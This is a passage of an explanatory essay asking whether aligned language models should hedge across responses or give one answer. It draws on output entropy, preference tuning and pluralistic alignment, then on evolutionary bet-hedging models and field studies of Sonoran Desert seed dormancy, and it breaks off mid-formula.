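# Should an aligned language model vary its answers or always give the same one?

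## What it means for a model to hedge or to collapse

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may give the same answer every time it receives a certain prompt, or its answers may vary. "What is the capital of France?" has one right answer, so a model that varied its answer would sometimes be wrong. But people also ask chatbots questions on which reasonable users want different things. For those questions, it is much less clear whether an aligned model (one whose developers have trained it to behave as people want) should settle on one answer.

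*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some users want a reply that affirms their beliefs, such as "May the love and support of your faith bring you strength". Others want a secular one, such as "Remember that healing takes time". Neither group is mistaken, and nothing in the message indicates which group the sender belongs to.

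Suppose 100 bereaved people send this message, and 70 would prefer the secular reply and 30 the religious one. A collapsed model sends the secular reply to all 100, so 70 people get the reply they prefer, and those who prefer the religious reply never do. A varied model might instead send the secular reply with probability 70% and the religious reply with probability 30%. About 49 of the 70 secular users and 9 of the 30 religious users then get the reply they prefer, for a total of about 58 people instead of 70. Variation therefore gives fewer people the reply they prefer, but it gives some religious users a reply meant for them. Whether that tradeoff is ever worthwhile depends on exactly what varies and what the developers are unsure about.

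### Probability and output entropy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Lambert's *Lecture 1*, the opening of a course on training chatbots, describes how a model produces a response by repeatedly predicting the next token from the tokens so far. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token it could produce, and the software picks one. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. So for any prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses.

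Operators can use a setting called temperature to change how the software picks from this distribution. At a temperature of one, the software draws tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. At zero, it always picks the most likely token, so even a model with a wide distribution gives the same answer each time it gets the same prompt.

Output entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over its possible responses to one prompt. The formula is

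$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of response $i$ and the unit is the bit. If a model has two possible responses and gives each a probability of 50%, the entropy is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1$ bit, the same as for a coin toss. If the split is 99% to 1%, the entropy is about $0.99 \times 0.0145 + 0.01 \times 6.64$, or 0.08 bits. The varied model in the bereavement example, with its 70/30 split, comes to 0.88 bits, and a model that always gives one response has an entropy of zero.

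Entropy measures only the spread of a model's answers. A model that chooses with equal probability between two insensitive condolences also scores one bit. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) note in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that high entropy may reflect real disagreement among people or unsupported uncertainty, and that a narrow distribution may be appropriate where people strongly agree.

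### Variety of wording and variety of substance

Another problem with counting responses is that a model can word one answer in many ways. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues give the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris". If a model produces each of these a third of the time, the entropy over exact wordings is 1.58 bits, although the model has given only one answer. They instead sample several responses, group two together if each implies the other, and compute the entropy over the groups. This semantic entropy is zero for the Paris example.

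Grouping answers by meaning takes judgement. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the procedure separated answers that gave a full date from an answer that gave only the year, though the difference probably did not matter to the question. Questions of value make grouping harder. One condolence might suggest a walk and another keeping a journal. These differ in meaning, but a user hoping for a prayer would find both equally irrelevant. For this topic, the most important variety is in the values that responses serve.

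Chatbot replies can look more varied than they are. Zhang and colleagues show four replies that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave, at a temperature of one, to a user who wanted to chat while putting off work. All four begin "Of course! I'm here to chat and help", and three go on to offer tips. A model has collapsed when it puts nearly all of its probability on one response, or on one meaning in different words. Raising the temperature may change the wording a lot without changing the meaning much.

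### Preference tuning

Developers first train a language model to predict text by a vast number of authors, so it can continue a prompt in many voices. Preference tuning then trains the model on human or AI judgements of which of its responses is better. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers use people's choices as a proxy for what people want from a response because nobody can write down a precise formula for it.

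The classic way to align a language model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People first rank the model's responses. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these rankings. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of responses that score well. On its own, this step would push the language model towards responses that the reward model overrates. To limit that, developers subtract a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty from the score, which grows as the language model's probabilities move away from their values before this training.

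Direct preference optimisation (DPO), now a standard alternative, does not use a reward model. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) explains that DPO rewrites the RLHF objective so that developers can train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

Such a procedure might narrow a model's answers because the reward model scores one response at a time. If labellers on average mildly prefer the secular condolence, it gets a slightly higher score every time. Nothing in the reward favours sending the spiritual condolence now and then, so it is mainly the KL penalty that keeps the distribution spread out. Labellers can also choose only among the responses they are shown. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the starting model hardly ever produces the spiritual condolence, the data will contain no comparison showing developers that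 some users prefer it.

### Four policies behind one word

In everyday English, a hedged answer is a guarded one, with "perhaps" and "on the other hand" in it. A gambler who hedges spreads money over several outcomes. For a language model, hedging can mean quite different policies, and people who argue about whether models should hedge may have different ones in mind. The table shows what the 100 bereaved users would get under each policy, with entropy computed over meanings.

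| Policy | What the users get | Output entropy |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed answer | The secular condolence, every time | About zero |
| Hedging across responses | One condolence each, by chance: secular for about 70 users, religious for about 30 | 0.88 bits |
| Hedging within a response | The same reply for everyone, with both secular and religious sources of comfort in it | About zero |
| Adapting | A reply that fits what the user has revealed, or a question about what would help | About zero for any given prompt |

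Hedging produces high entropy only when it occurs across responses, so low entropy does not establish that a model neglects the minority. A model that gives everyone the same two-sided reply has also collapsed by the definition above, which is a good reason not to treat "collapse" as a criticism.

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) makes the same distinction between diversity across responses and pluralism within one response. The distinction also applies to factual uncertainty. If the evidence makes a claim 80% likely, a model that hedges within its response says "probably" every time, while a model that hedges across responses says "yes" to four out of five users and "no" to the fifth. Hedging within the response is clearly better for a question of fact, since each user learns how strong the evidence is. It's less obviously better for a condolence, because a reply that tries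 to include something for everyone may not comfort anyone very much.

A single response can also be fixed in one part and varied in another. Dhingra's example is the question "How should I manage my severe chronic pain?" The model should be consistent about drug interactions and safe doses but still offer a range of treatments.

Adapting depends on evidence about the particular user. The user may state it, or the model may infer it (from a mention of a funeral Mass, say) or ask for it. *FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) separates adapting from the default, which is how a model answers when the prompt says nothing about the user's values. It gives models the same personal dilemmas under three conditions. In the first, the user never names a faith. In the second, one added line identifies the user as a practising member of a tradition, such as Catholicism. In the third, the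 model gets that tradition's own guide to giving counsel. *FaithfulBench* calls the gain from the added line the "recognition gap", which shows how much better the model could have served the user if it had known their faith.

Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, are concerned with defaults that leave religion out of answers about grief, marriage or forgiveness. They suggest that a model might mention religious resources as one possible path, which is hedging within a response, or ask whether the user would like guidance from a religious perspective, which is adapting. Neither suggestion requires the model to vary its answers at random. The default still matters for a model that adapts, because a model that receives only "I'm struggling with a loss" has to reply with something, even if it's a question.

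### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

Researchers on "pluralistic alignment" address similar questions with different categories. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) criticizes preference tuning for fitting a model to an average preference and treating the differences between people as noise. It defines three ways for a model to be pluralistic instead.

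An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. A steerably pluralistic model faithfully reflects a given perspective when told to. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some reference population does.

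Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the difference with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Overton pluralism requires the model to cover the defensible positions: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, or keep current access. To test steerable pluralism, someone tells the model to put access for people with limited mobility first and checks whether its answer follows that priority coherently. If residents split 50%, 30% and 20% over the three positions, a distributionally pluralistic model gives the three answers in those shares.

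These definitions match the four policies only roughly. Covering the Overton window in a single response is hedging within a response. Distributional pluralism is hedging across responses in proportions copied from a population, but a developer could choose other proportions. Adapting requires steerability, which is how well a model takes up a perspective when told to, but a highly steerable model could still never notice an unstated clue or ask a question. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview of the field, classes personalisation as steerable pluralism, while Wu and Bodhwani keep it separate, arguing that predicting one person's preferences accurately does not show that a model represents the disagreements in a population. Keeping it separate is more useful here, because a model can also match a population and still serve its members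 badly.

Wu and Bodhwani show this with two hypothetical groups of equal size. One group prefers option A with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still matches the overall 50/50 split. The 70/30 condolence model has a milder form of the same weakness, because it matches its population exactly but sends 42 people out of 100 the reply they did not want. Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism mainly for simulating populations, such as when piloting a survey, and they say its randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control. Their recommendation therefore gives little support for randomising the advice a particular person receives.

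Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that each kind of pluralism has difficulties. Covering every reasonable view can produce false balance if the developer misjudges which views are reasonable. Steering a model by broad group labels can reduce people to stereotypes. Copying a population's opinions requires someone to choose the population, and it reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity.

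### What the developer is unsure about

"The model is uncertain about human values" can mean at least three things, and they call for different responses.

The developer may not know which kind of user is asking. In the bereavement example, the developer knows that the two groups split 70 to 30, but the individual sender could belong to either. Evidence about the user reduces this uncertainty. If the model serves one user badly, that does not affect whether it serves the next one well.

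Even when the kind of user is settled, what that user wants may not be. A practising Catholic who has lost a parent may want a prayer today and help with the funeral arrangements tomorrow, and may not know which until someone offers. People also want things that conflict. In Kadous and colleagues' test, the user pushes back after the first reply and presses for the answer they would rather hear. The judges score the model against the user's professed tradition, as stated in its own texts, rather than against what the user is now asking for. That is one defensible way to decide what such a person "really" wants, but a different benchmark could have chosen the opposite.

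Finally, the developer may be unsure which values are right for everyone, for example whether a chatbot should ever help someone plan an assisted death. Learning more about the user does not settle this. If a fixed policy rests on the wrong values, it is wrong in every conversation, whereas a mistake about which kind of user is asking harms only some users.

A genotype, an organism's inherited makeup, sets the odds for many offspring much as a model sets the odds for many responses. Evolutionary biologists have worked out when a lineage does better in the long run by producing offspring of several forms, a strategy they call bet-hedging. The advantage depends heavily on whether bad luck affects all the offspring together or each one separately.

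## Bet-hedging models and the conditions they set

A lineage grows by multiplication, because each generation's offspring become the next generation's parents. If the average number of offspring stays the same, variation between generations makes the lineage grow less. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment*, compares two families that both average two offspring per generation. In the first, an animal has two offspring and each of those has two, which makes four grandchildren. In the second, an animal has three offspring and each of those has one, which makes three grandchildren.

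To see why this holds in general, let $\lambda_t$ be a lineage's growth factor in year $t$. A lineage that starts with $N_0$ members has $N_T = N_0\,\lambda_1\lambda_2\cdots\lambda_T$ members after $T$ years. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{N_T}{N_0} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln\lambda_t$$

If good and bad years come at random with fixed odds, the average on the right settles, over a long enough run, at the expected value of $\ln\lambda$. The lineage then grows about as fast as if it had multiplied by the same factor every year:

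$$G = e^{E[\ln\lambda]}$$

Biologists call this factor geometric mean fitness. When two kinds of year are equally likely, it is the square root of the product of their growth factors.

A useful approximation is $G \approx \mu - \sigma^2/2\mu$, where $\mu$ is the ordinary (arithmetic) mean of the growth factors and $\sigma^2$ is their variance. Frank's second family has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, so the approximation gives 1.75. The true value is $\sqrt{3 \times 1}$, or 1.73. So a strategy can have a lower average and still grow faster if it reduces the variance enough, which is called bet-hedging. Starrfelt and Kokko (2012), in *Bet-hedging*, point out that a strict definition requires the lower average. If a strategy raises the average, biologists don't need bet-hedging to explain why it spreads.

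### Cohen's seeds

The classic model comes from *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment* (Cohen, 1966). It describes an annual plant whose seeds either germinate, with a yield that depends on the year, or lie dormant in the soil, where some die. The problem is to find what fraction of the seeds should germinate when nothing indicates what the coming year will be like.

Suppose that a dormant seed survives the year with probability 0.9. A seed that germinates yields 4 new seeds in a good year and none in a bad year, and the two kinds of year are equally likely. If a fraction $g$ germinates, the growth factors are

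$$\lambda_{\text{good}} = 0.9(1-g) + 4g, \qquad \lambda_{\text{bad}} = 0.9(1-g)$$

| Fraction germinating | Good year | Bad year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.355 | 2.00 | 0.58 | 1.29 | 1.08 |
| 0.6 | 2.76 | 0.36 | 1.56 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 3.38 | 0.18 | 1.78 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |

Full germination has the highest arithmetic mean, 2, but a lineage that uses it goes extinct in the first bad year. The chance of ten good years in a row is 1 in 1,024, and a lineage that gets them multiplies about a million times over. Averaged over many lineages, growth after ten years is therefore 1,024-fold, or $2^{10}$, even though nearly every lineage has died out and the few survivors account for the whole average.

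A lineage whose seeds never germinate shrinks by 10% a year. The best fraction lies in between. For a probability $p$ of a good year, a yield $Y$ and a dormant survival rate $s$, setting the derivative of $E[\ln\lambda]$ to zero gives

$$g^* = \frac{pY - s}{Y - s}$$

Here that is $1.1/3.1$, or about 35%, and the lineage grows by about 7.8% a year. It grows only if the fraction is between about 11% and 60%.

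Under the same formula, if the yield is 100 seeds instead of 4, the best germination fraction rises to 0.495, close to the 50% chance of a good year. According to Rees (1994), Cohen's general result is that when yields are large, the best fraction is roughly the probability that reproduction succeeds.

Whether hedging helps depends on how bad the bad years are. Suppose a seed that germinates in a bad year yields 0.6 seeds on average instead of none. Full germination then has the highest geometric mean (1.55) as well as the highest arithmetic mean, and keeping seeds in the soil slows the lineage's growth. Dormancy helps only when the average yield in a bad year falls below about half a seed.

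### Kelly's gambler and probability matching

Ten years before Cohen, Kelly worked out the same mathematics for gambling in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956). His gambler receives tips over an unreliable wire and bets at even money. If the tips are right 60% of the time, staking everything on each one multiplies the gambler's expected capital by 1.2 per bet, but eventually a tip is wrong and the gambler loses everything. Kelly's gambler instead maximises the expected logarithm of capital. Here that means staking 20% of capital on each bet, which makes it grow by about 2% per bet in the long run.

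With even odds and no bookmaker's cut, staking 20% of the money on the tipped team and holding back the rest has the same result as putting 60% on that team and 40% on the other, because equal stakes of 40% on each team cancel out. The gambler is therefore spreading the money in proportion to the probabilities, which is called probability matching.

Kelly showed that this holds for any number of outcomes. Let $a_i$ be the share of capital on outcome $i$, which has probability $p_i$ and pays $o_i$ dollars for each dollar staked. If outcome $i$ happens, capital multiplies by $a_i o_i$, so the expected logarithm is

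$$\sum_i p_i \ln a_i + \sum_i p_i \ln o_i$$

The gambler controls only the first sum, which is largest when $a_i = p_i$. The best way to split the money therefore does not depend on the odds.

Matching is optimal here because a dollar on the wrong outcome returns nothing. Cohen's seeds come close to this condition when yields are very large. Germinated seeds are worthless in a bad year, and a dormant seed in a good year is worth almost nothing compared with what it could have produced. At a yield of 4, a dormant seed is still worth something in a good year, so the best germination fraction is 35% instead of 50%. Kelly's result changes similarly if the racetrack takes a cut. The gambler then does best to hold back some cash, and the stakes no longer match the probabilities.

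### Adaptive coin-flipping

In Cohen's model, a seed either germinates or waits. In 1982, Cooper and Kaplan applied the same reasoning to traits in general and called it "adaptive coin-flipping". Cooper (2013) explains it with imaginary rabbits in *How Portfolio Theory Parallels Evolutionary Biology and Predicts Design by Coin-flipping*. Half of all winters are snowy, at random, and the rabbits can't predict which. White rabbits triple in number over a snowy winter and hold steady over a snowless one, and dark rabbits do the reverse. Over ten winters, five of them snowy, an all-white or all-dark population multiplies by 243. A population that starts every winter half white and half dark doubles each time and multiplies by 1,024.

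It is hard for the population to start every winter half white and half dark. If rabbits inherited their parents' colour, a single snowy winter would leave the population 75% white. Coin-flipping solves this because every rabbit carries the same genes, which set the odds of each colour, and chance events during development determine each rabbit's colour. White and dark parents then have the same mix of young. An observer who only counted colours could not distinguish this from a mix of two genotypes, a problem that *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* notes for real populations.

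So far, a rabbit loses nothing by being either colour, since both do equally well on average. Cooper then makes dark rabbits less successful, so that their numbers merely double in snowless winters. A white rabbit now averages 2 descendants per winter and a dark one 1.5. Even so, the fastest-growing population is 75% white and 25% dark. It grows 298-fold in ten winters, while an all-white population grows 243-fold. Cooper calls the dark rabbits "the losers of a forced gamble", and a rabbit that could choose its colour to maximise its own expected number of descendants would choose white.

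Randomising can therefore benefit the genotype without benefiting the individual. According to *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging*, the geometric mean principle describes what is maximised across a population, not an individual's best choice. The same conflict would arise wherever someone randomises on behalf of many people who each care about their own result.

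Outside Kelly's setting, probability matching can do worse than not hedging at all. Consider the rabbits again, in the version where both colours triple in the winters that suit them. If 70% of winters are snowy, the best mixture is 90% white, which grows by a factor of 2.17 per winter. An all-white population grows by 2.16, and one that matches the probabilities, at 70% white, grows by only 2.13. Once 75% of winters are snowy, all white is the best policy. There is much less to insure against in this version because rabbits with the wrong coat survive, though their numbers don't grow.

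### Shared luck and separate luck

Every rabbit faces the same winter. In *Evolution in a variable environment*, Frank and Slatkin (1990) worked out how much sharing a winter matters by splitting the variance of a genotype's success into the variance of each individual's success and the correlation between individuals.

Suppose a genotype has $n$ members, each with variance $\sigma^2$ in its number of offspring, and any two members' numbers in the same year have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the genotype's average is

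$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

For a large population, the second term vanishes and the variance is $\rho\sigma^2$. Starrfelt and Kokko put this into the earlier approximation for the geometric mean:

$$G \approx \mu - \frac{\rho\sigma^2}{2\mu}$$

The penalty for variation applies in full when all members of a genotype share the same luck ($\rho = 1$). It disappears when each member has its own luck ($\rho$ close to 0), and the genotype with the highest arithmetic mean then wins. Diversifying helps by lowering $\rho$, so it can do little for a genotype whose members already have separate luck.

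Suppose Cohen's seeds are scattered over thousands of sites, each with an independent 50% chance of a good year, and every other number stays the same. About half the germinating seeds now succeed every year. A lineage that germinates all its seeds doubles annually, with almost no risk of extinction, while one that germinates 35% grows by only 29%. Each seed faces the same risk as before. Full germination, which guaranteed extinction before, is now the best strategy only because the failures no longer come all at once.

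Real luck is usually partly shared. If 75% of sites do well in a good year and 25% in a bad year, the correlation between seeds is 0.25. Full germination is still best, with growth factors of 3 in a good year and 1 in a bad year. In this version of the model, dormancy starts to help only when the correlation is above 0.55, so seeds must share a lot of their luck.

This result rules out some appealing examples of hedging. Starrfelt and Kokko consider a mother who can lay two eggs in one nest or in two, when each nest has an independent 50% chance of flooding. Using two nests makes her own outcome less variable, but in a large population the genotype's losses and gains average out either way. Using two is therefore a bad strategy if building the second nest even slightly reduces her expected number of surviving offspring. *A Model of the Effect of Uncertainty on the C elegans L2/L2d Decision*,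 a study of how young roundworms choose between two paths of development, reaches the same conclusion. All worms with the same information should do the same thing if their luck is independent, but if they share their luck, it may be best for the genotype that some worms make choices that are bad for them individually.

Local competition is an exception. Overton and Sharkey (2021), in *Evolutionary bet-hedging in structured populations*, modelled populations in which each individual competes only with its immediate neighbours to fill a vacant place. Hedging against independent risks can evolve in a population of any size if each contest involves few individuals, because luck does not average out in such a small group.

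Luck can also average out over time. Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen (2019), in *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations*, compared a safe option that always yields 1.8 with a risky one that yields 0.2 or 3.8 with equal probability. If an animal chooses once in its life and the whole population shares the result, the risky option has a geometric mean of 0.87, far below the safe option's 1.8. But if payoffs add up over several choices before the animal reproduces, good and bad results partly cancel, and only the variation left in the total reduces long-term growth. With five choices the two options are about equal, and with more than five the risky option is better.

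Besides compounding, competition within a single generation is a reason to avoid variation, and this is Frank's main argument. If a genotype makes up half of a population and its rivals have one offspring each, its success relative to the population average is 1.33 when its members have two offspring each, 1 when they have one, and 0 when they have none. Going from one offspring to two therefore adds 0.33, while going from one to none subtracts 1. Each extra offspring adds less because, when a common genotype does well, its members compete mostly with each other.

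Diminishing value can also apply to a single animal. Haaland and colleagues give the example of food, which matters less as the animal fills up. A steady supply then gives it the highest expected success, so caution is in the animal's own interest and doesn't count as bet-hedging.

### Conservative hedging, diversified hedging and plasticity

A genotype can hedge by reducing either factor in the formula's $\rho\sigma^2$ term. Conservative bet-hedging reduces $\sigma^2$ by making every individual a cautious all-rounder, while diversified bet-hedging reduces $\rho$ by producing several kinds of specialist. Starrfelt and Kokko compare the two using a plant that lives through wet and dry years, which are equally likely and the same for the whole population. The first four rows of the table are theirs, and the last adds a plant that always develops the right form for the year.

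| Genotype | Dry year | Wet year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry-year specialist | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.790 | 0.762 |
| Wet-year specialist | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.800 | 0.775 |
| Conservative hedger | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 |
| Diversified hedger (44% dry-year form) | 0.776 | 0.815 | 0.796 | 0.795 |
| Plastic, with a perfect cue | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The wet-year specialist does best on average, but both hedgers outgrow it. The diversified hedger outgrows the conservative one by only 1.3% per generation, and a slightly better conservative hedger, scoring 0.80 in both kinds of year, would beat it. Whether diversifying beats caution therefore depends on how good a compromise is available. Every offspring of the conservative hedger does tolerably well, while around half of the diversified hedger's offspring are the wrong form for the year they live in.

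Starrfelt and Kokko regard the two kinds of hedging as ends of a continuum, since a strategy can reduce both the individual variance $\sigma^2$ and the correlation $\rho$. In their example, both are lower for a diversified genotype than for the dry-year specialist.

Plasticity beats both hedgers by a wide margin, but it needs a cue. Cohen's *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment when a correlation may exist* extended the seed model to organisms that receive some information about the conditions ahead. Seeds with a perfect forecast would all germinate before good years and all wait before bad ones. With the earlier numbers, their growth factors would be 4 and 0.9, for a geometric mean of 1.90. That is growth of 90% a year, compared with 7.8% for the best hedge without a forecast.

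An imperfect forecast is still valuable. If it is right 80% of the time, the best policy is for 74% of seeds to germinate after a favourable forecast and none after an unfavourable one. The lineage then grows by about 31% a year. The plant hedges only after a favourable forecast, because a mistake there does so much harm. It could give up as much as 17% of its growth each year to get this forecast and still match the best hedger without one.

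Kelly found the same thing for the gambler. A better tip shifts the stakes towards one outcome, and with a perfect tip the gambler should bet everything on that outcome. Kelly also showed that the most that tips can add to the growth rate of capital, measured in bits, equals the rate at which they transmit information about the results.

A cue also has to come early enough for the organism to respond, and the response can't take too many resources. *Bet-hedging in innate and adaptive immune systems* says that hedging tends to arise when the environment is hard to predict, or when responding to it is infeasible or takes too many resources. For example, a rabbit that detects snow only after its dark coat has grown in can't use that information to match its coat to the snow.

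### What the geometric mean leaves out

The derivation of the geometric mean assumed a long run, but a small population may not last that long. Okabe and Yoshimura (2022), in *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty*, looked for the strategy that minimises the chance of extinction instead of maximising growth. One of their examples is a butterfly that divides its eggs between two habitats. In the rich habitat, the eggs multiply fivefold two times out of three, but grazing animals destroy nearly all of them the rest of the time. In the poor habitat, their number always falls by 30%. Putting 62% of the eggs in the rich habitat gives the highest geometric mean, while putting 41% there gives the lowest long-run risk of extinction. Under the same criterion, the gambler with a 60% chance of winning should not bet at all.

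Mendívil-Carboni, Mazo and Dinis (2026), in *Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments*, tested which of these goals evolution would favour. They simulated populations of up to 100 individuals of two types. One type reproduces quickly in good times and dies quickly in harsh ones. The other is slow and hardy, rather like the persister cells that help bacteria survive antibiotics. Each individual inherits a probability of having fast-type offspring, which can mutate. Growth was fastest with about 80% fast-type offspring, and extinction was least likely with almost none. The populations evolved a proportion between the two, which moved closer to the growth-maximising one as the researchers allowed larger populations.

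Small size does not always favour caution, although it seems to in both studies. In *Geometric-Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long-Term Survival Probability*, Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025) simulated a million lineages of 100 individuals for each of several strategies, including the two specialists from the wet-and-dry table and an even mixture of them. The mixture has the highest geometric mean, and for about 30 generations it was the most likely to survive, but after about 40 the wet-year specialist had overtaken it. In another comparison, the most variable of three strategies with the same geometric mean (0.775) had the best chance of survival after 15 generations.

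This is a counterexample, though a fairly narrow one, to the idea that a higher geometric mean always means better survival. Okabe and colleagues treated the scores in the table as actual growth factors, so all the lineages shrank by at least 20% per generation on average. By generation 30, the mixture had about 0.1 individuals left per starting lineage. Such a lineage lasts only with a run of exceptional luck, so more variation helps. Okabe and colleagues describe the differences between the strategies as extremely small and say that the geometric mean can still serve as a guide.

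Competition in small populations causes a separate problem. Weissman, Raynes and Weinreich (2024), in *Beyond the (geometric) mean*, challenge the rule that bet-hedging evolves if and only if it has the higher geometric mean. According to Okabe and colleagues' summary of that paper, the strategies' chances of taking over can reverse in populations of around 100 when the geometric means differ by about 0.01. The conservative and diversified hedgers in the table differ by that amount.

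By contrast, *The evolutionary advantage of heritable phenotypic heterogeneity* found that the best rate of switching between two forms was nearly the same in finite populations as in infinite ones, even when population size varied tenfold. The geometric mean is probably a good guide for large lineages that are not dying out, but it is not enough to predict which strategy survives in small or dying ones.

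### Four conditions for hedging

Producing a mixture of forms pays only under fairly demanding conditions. The models suggest four, and a mixture needs all of them.

1. Gains compound or have diminishing value. Kelly imagines a gambler whose wife allows him one dollar a week to bet and does not let him reinvest his winnings. His gains now add up instead of multiplying, and he should put the whole dollar on the single best bet every week. In the long run, he will certainly end up ahead of anyone who divides the dollar differently.

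2. Luck is shared. Individual failures can be frequent and severe without giving any reason to hedge, provided that they happen independently and the lineage is large. The danger comes from a single event that makes the same choice fail for nearly everyone.

3. No usable cue arrives in time. A cue can fail to be usable by being unreliable, expensive or late. Since even a moderately reliable one can be worth more than the best blind mixture, it makes sense to look for a cue before working out what the mixture should be.

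4. No single cautious option does nearly as well. "Nearly" matters because producing several forms may have costs of its own, and a 1% advantage would not cover much. The cautious option need not be a special compromise, either. When plants in bad years still leave 0.6 seeds each, ordinary full germination is safe enough.

When all four conditions hold, the right proportions still depend on the payoffs, and they match the probabilities only if the wrong choice is close to worthless. Desert annuals are a natural place to look for all four, since a dry year can kill every seedling in a valley at once.

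## Field evidence from seed dormancy

Annual desert plants leave living seeds in the soil every year, as Cohen's model predicts. But a seed may also stay dormant because it got too little rain or lay too deep. Dormancy counts as bet-hedging only if holding seeds back lowers a plant's arithmetic mean fitness and raises its geometric mean fitness in its natural conditions.

The biologist Andrew Simons sorted the evidence for bet-hedging into six grades. Evidence is in the lowest grade when researchers have only described a trait that might be a hedge. It reaches the highest when they have calculated how much a lineage should hedge, given the fluctuations it faces, and found that it hedges about that much. To get from the lowest grade to the highest, they have to identify the unpredictable condition, show that a single genotype produces the variety, and measure how the trait affects success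 over good years and bad.

Krams, Krama and colleagues (2021) use these grades to assess their own work on fruit flies in *Serotoninergic Modulation of Phototactic Variability Underpins a Bet-Hedging Strategy in Drosophila melanogaster*. They bred flies from wild parents caught in Finland and Kenya, raised them in identical conditions and gave each fly 40 choices between a lit path and a dark one. Differences in how consistently individual flies chose the light were about 65% larger than chance would produce among the Finnish flies and about 30% larger among the Kenyan ones. This fits the theory, since Finnish weather is less predictable. But the two places differ in many other ways, and Krams and colleagues did not measure whether more varied families leave more descendants in Finnish weather.

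Few cases have been tested much further, because the evidence takes so long to collect. A disastrous year may come only once a decade, and researchers have to be recording survival and reproduction when it does. Comparing predictable places with unpredictable ones can also mislead. In *Phenotypic diversity as an adaptation to environmental uncertainty*, Donaldson-Matasci, Lachmann and Bergstrom (2008) found that producing several forms is advantageous only within a certain range of environmental variation. For instance, Cooper's equally successful white and dark rabbits do best with one colour once 75% of winters are of one kind. Two populations beyond that point could face different amounts of uncertainty, yet neither would benefit from hedging.

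### The annuals of Tumamoc Hill

Some of the strongest evidence comes from Tumamoc Hill in Tucson, Arizona, where ecologists have recorded the winter annuals of the Sonoran Desert since 1982. These plants germinate after rain between October and January, flower in early spring and die before the heat and drought of May. *Within‐and among‐year germination in Sonoran Desert winter annuals* (Gremer, Kimball and Venable, 2016) describes how researchers visit the plots after every autumn and winter rain, map each new seedling and follow it until it dies. Since the 1989–90 season they have also taken soil samples, usually in February, when germination is over but the new seeds have not yet fallen. They use the numbers of seedlings and of seeds still in the soil to calculate the fraction that germinated that year.

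Adondakis and Venable (2004), in *Dormancy and Germination in a Guild of Sonoran Desert Annuals*, exposed seeds of eight species to many combinations of summer heat and rain, germination temperature, day length and starting date. Germination was usually below 50%, and many viable seeds did not germinate under any combination, so poor weather alone does not explain why seeds stay in the ground.

If this dormancy is a hedge, species that run greater risks above ground should hold back more seeds. *Bet Hedging in a Guild of Desert Annuals* (Venable, 2007) tested this on ten species with 22 years of data. For each species and year, Venable multiplied the share of seedlings that survived to reproduce by the average number of seeds per survivor. Species in which this product varied more from year to year had a smaller share of their seeds germinate on average. Their success also tended to depend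 more on the season's rainfall.

This is good evidence that dormancy is correlated with risk. Venable calls it a definitive test, but ten species that differ in many other traits can't show that risk is the only cause. The comparison also tests only the direction of the effect. A species that holds back more seeds than its neighbours could still be holding back far too few or far too many.

### Predicting the right amount

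Gremer and Venable examined how much seed should stay dormant in *Bet hedging in desert winter annual plants* (2013). Their full study, published in 2014, used 30 years of data and covered 12 species. They first calculated how each species would fare at different germination fractions. Fractions below 100% lowered the arithmetic mean and the variance of success but raised the geometric mean, so dormancy met the definition of bet-hedging. They then compared the best fraction with the observed one, using one model with competition between plants and one without.

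Cuello, Gremer and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals*, write the model with competition as

$$n_{t+1} = \frac{g\,K_t\,s_{\text{new}}}{1 + a\,g\,n_t}\,n_t + (1-g)\,s_{\text{old}}\,n_t$$

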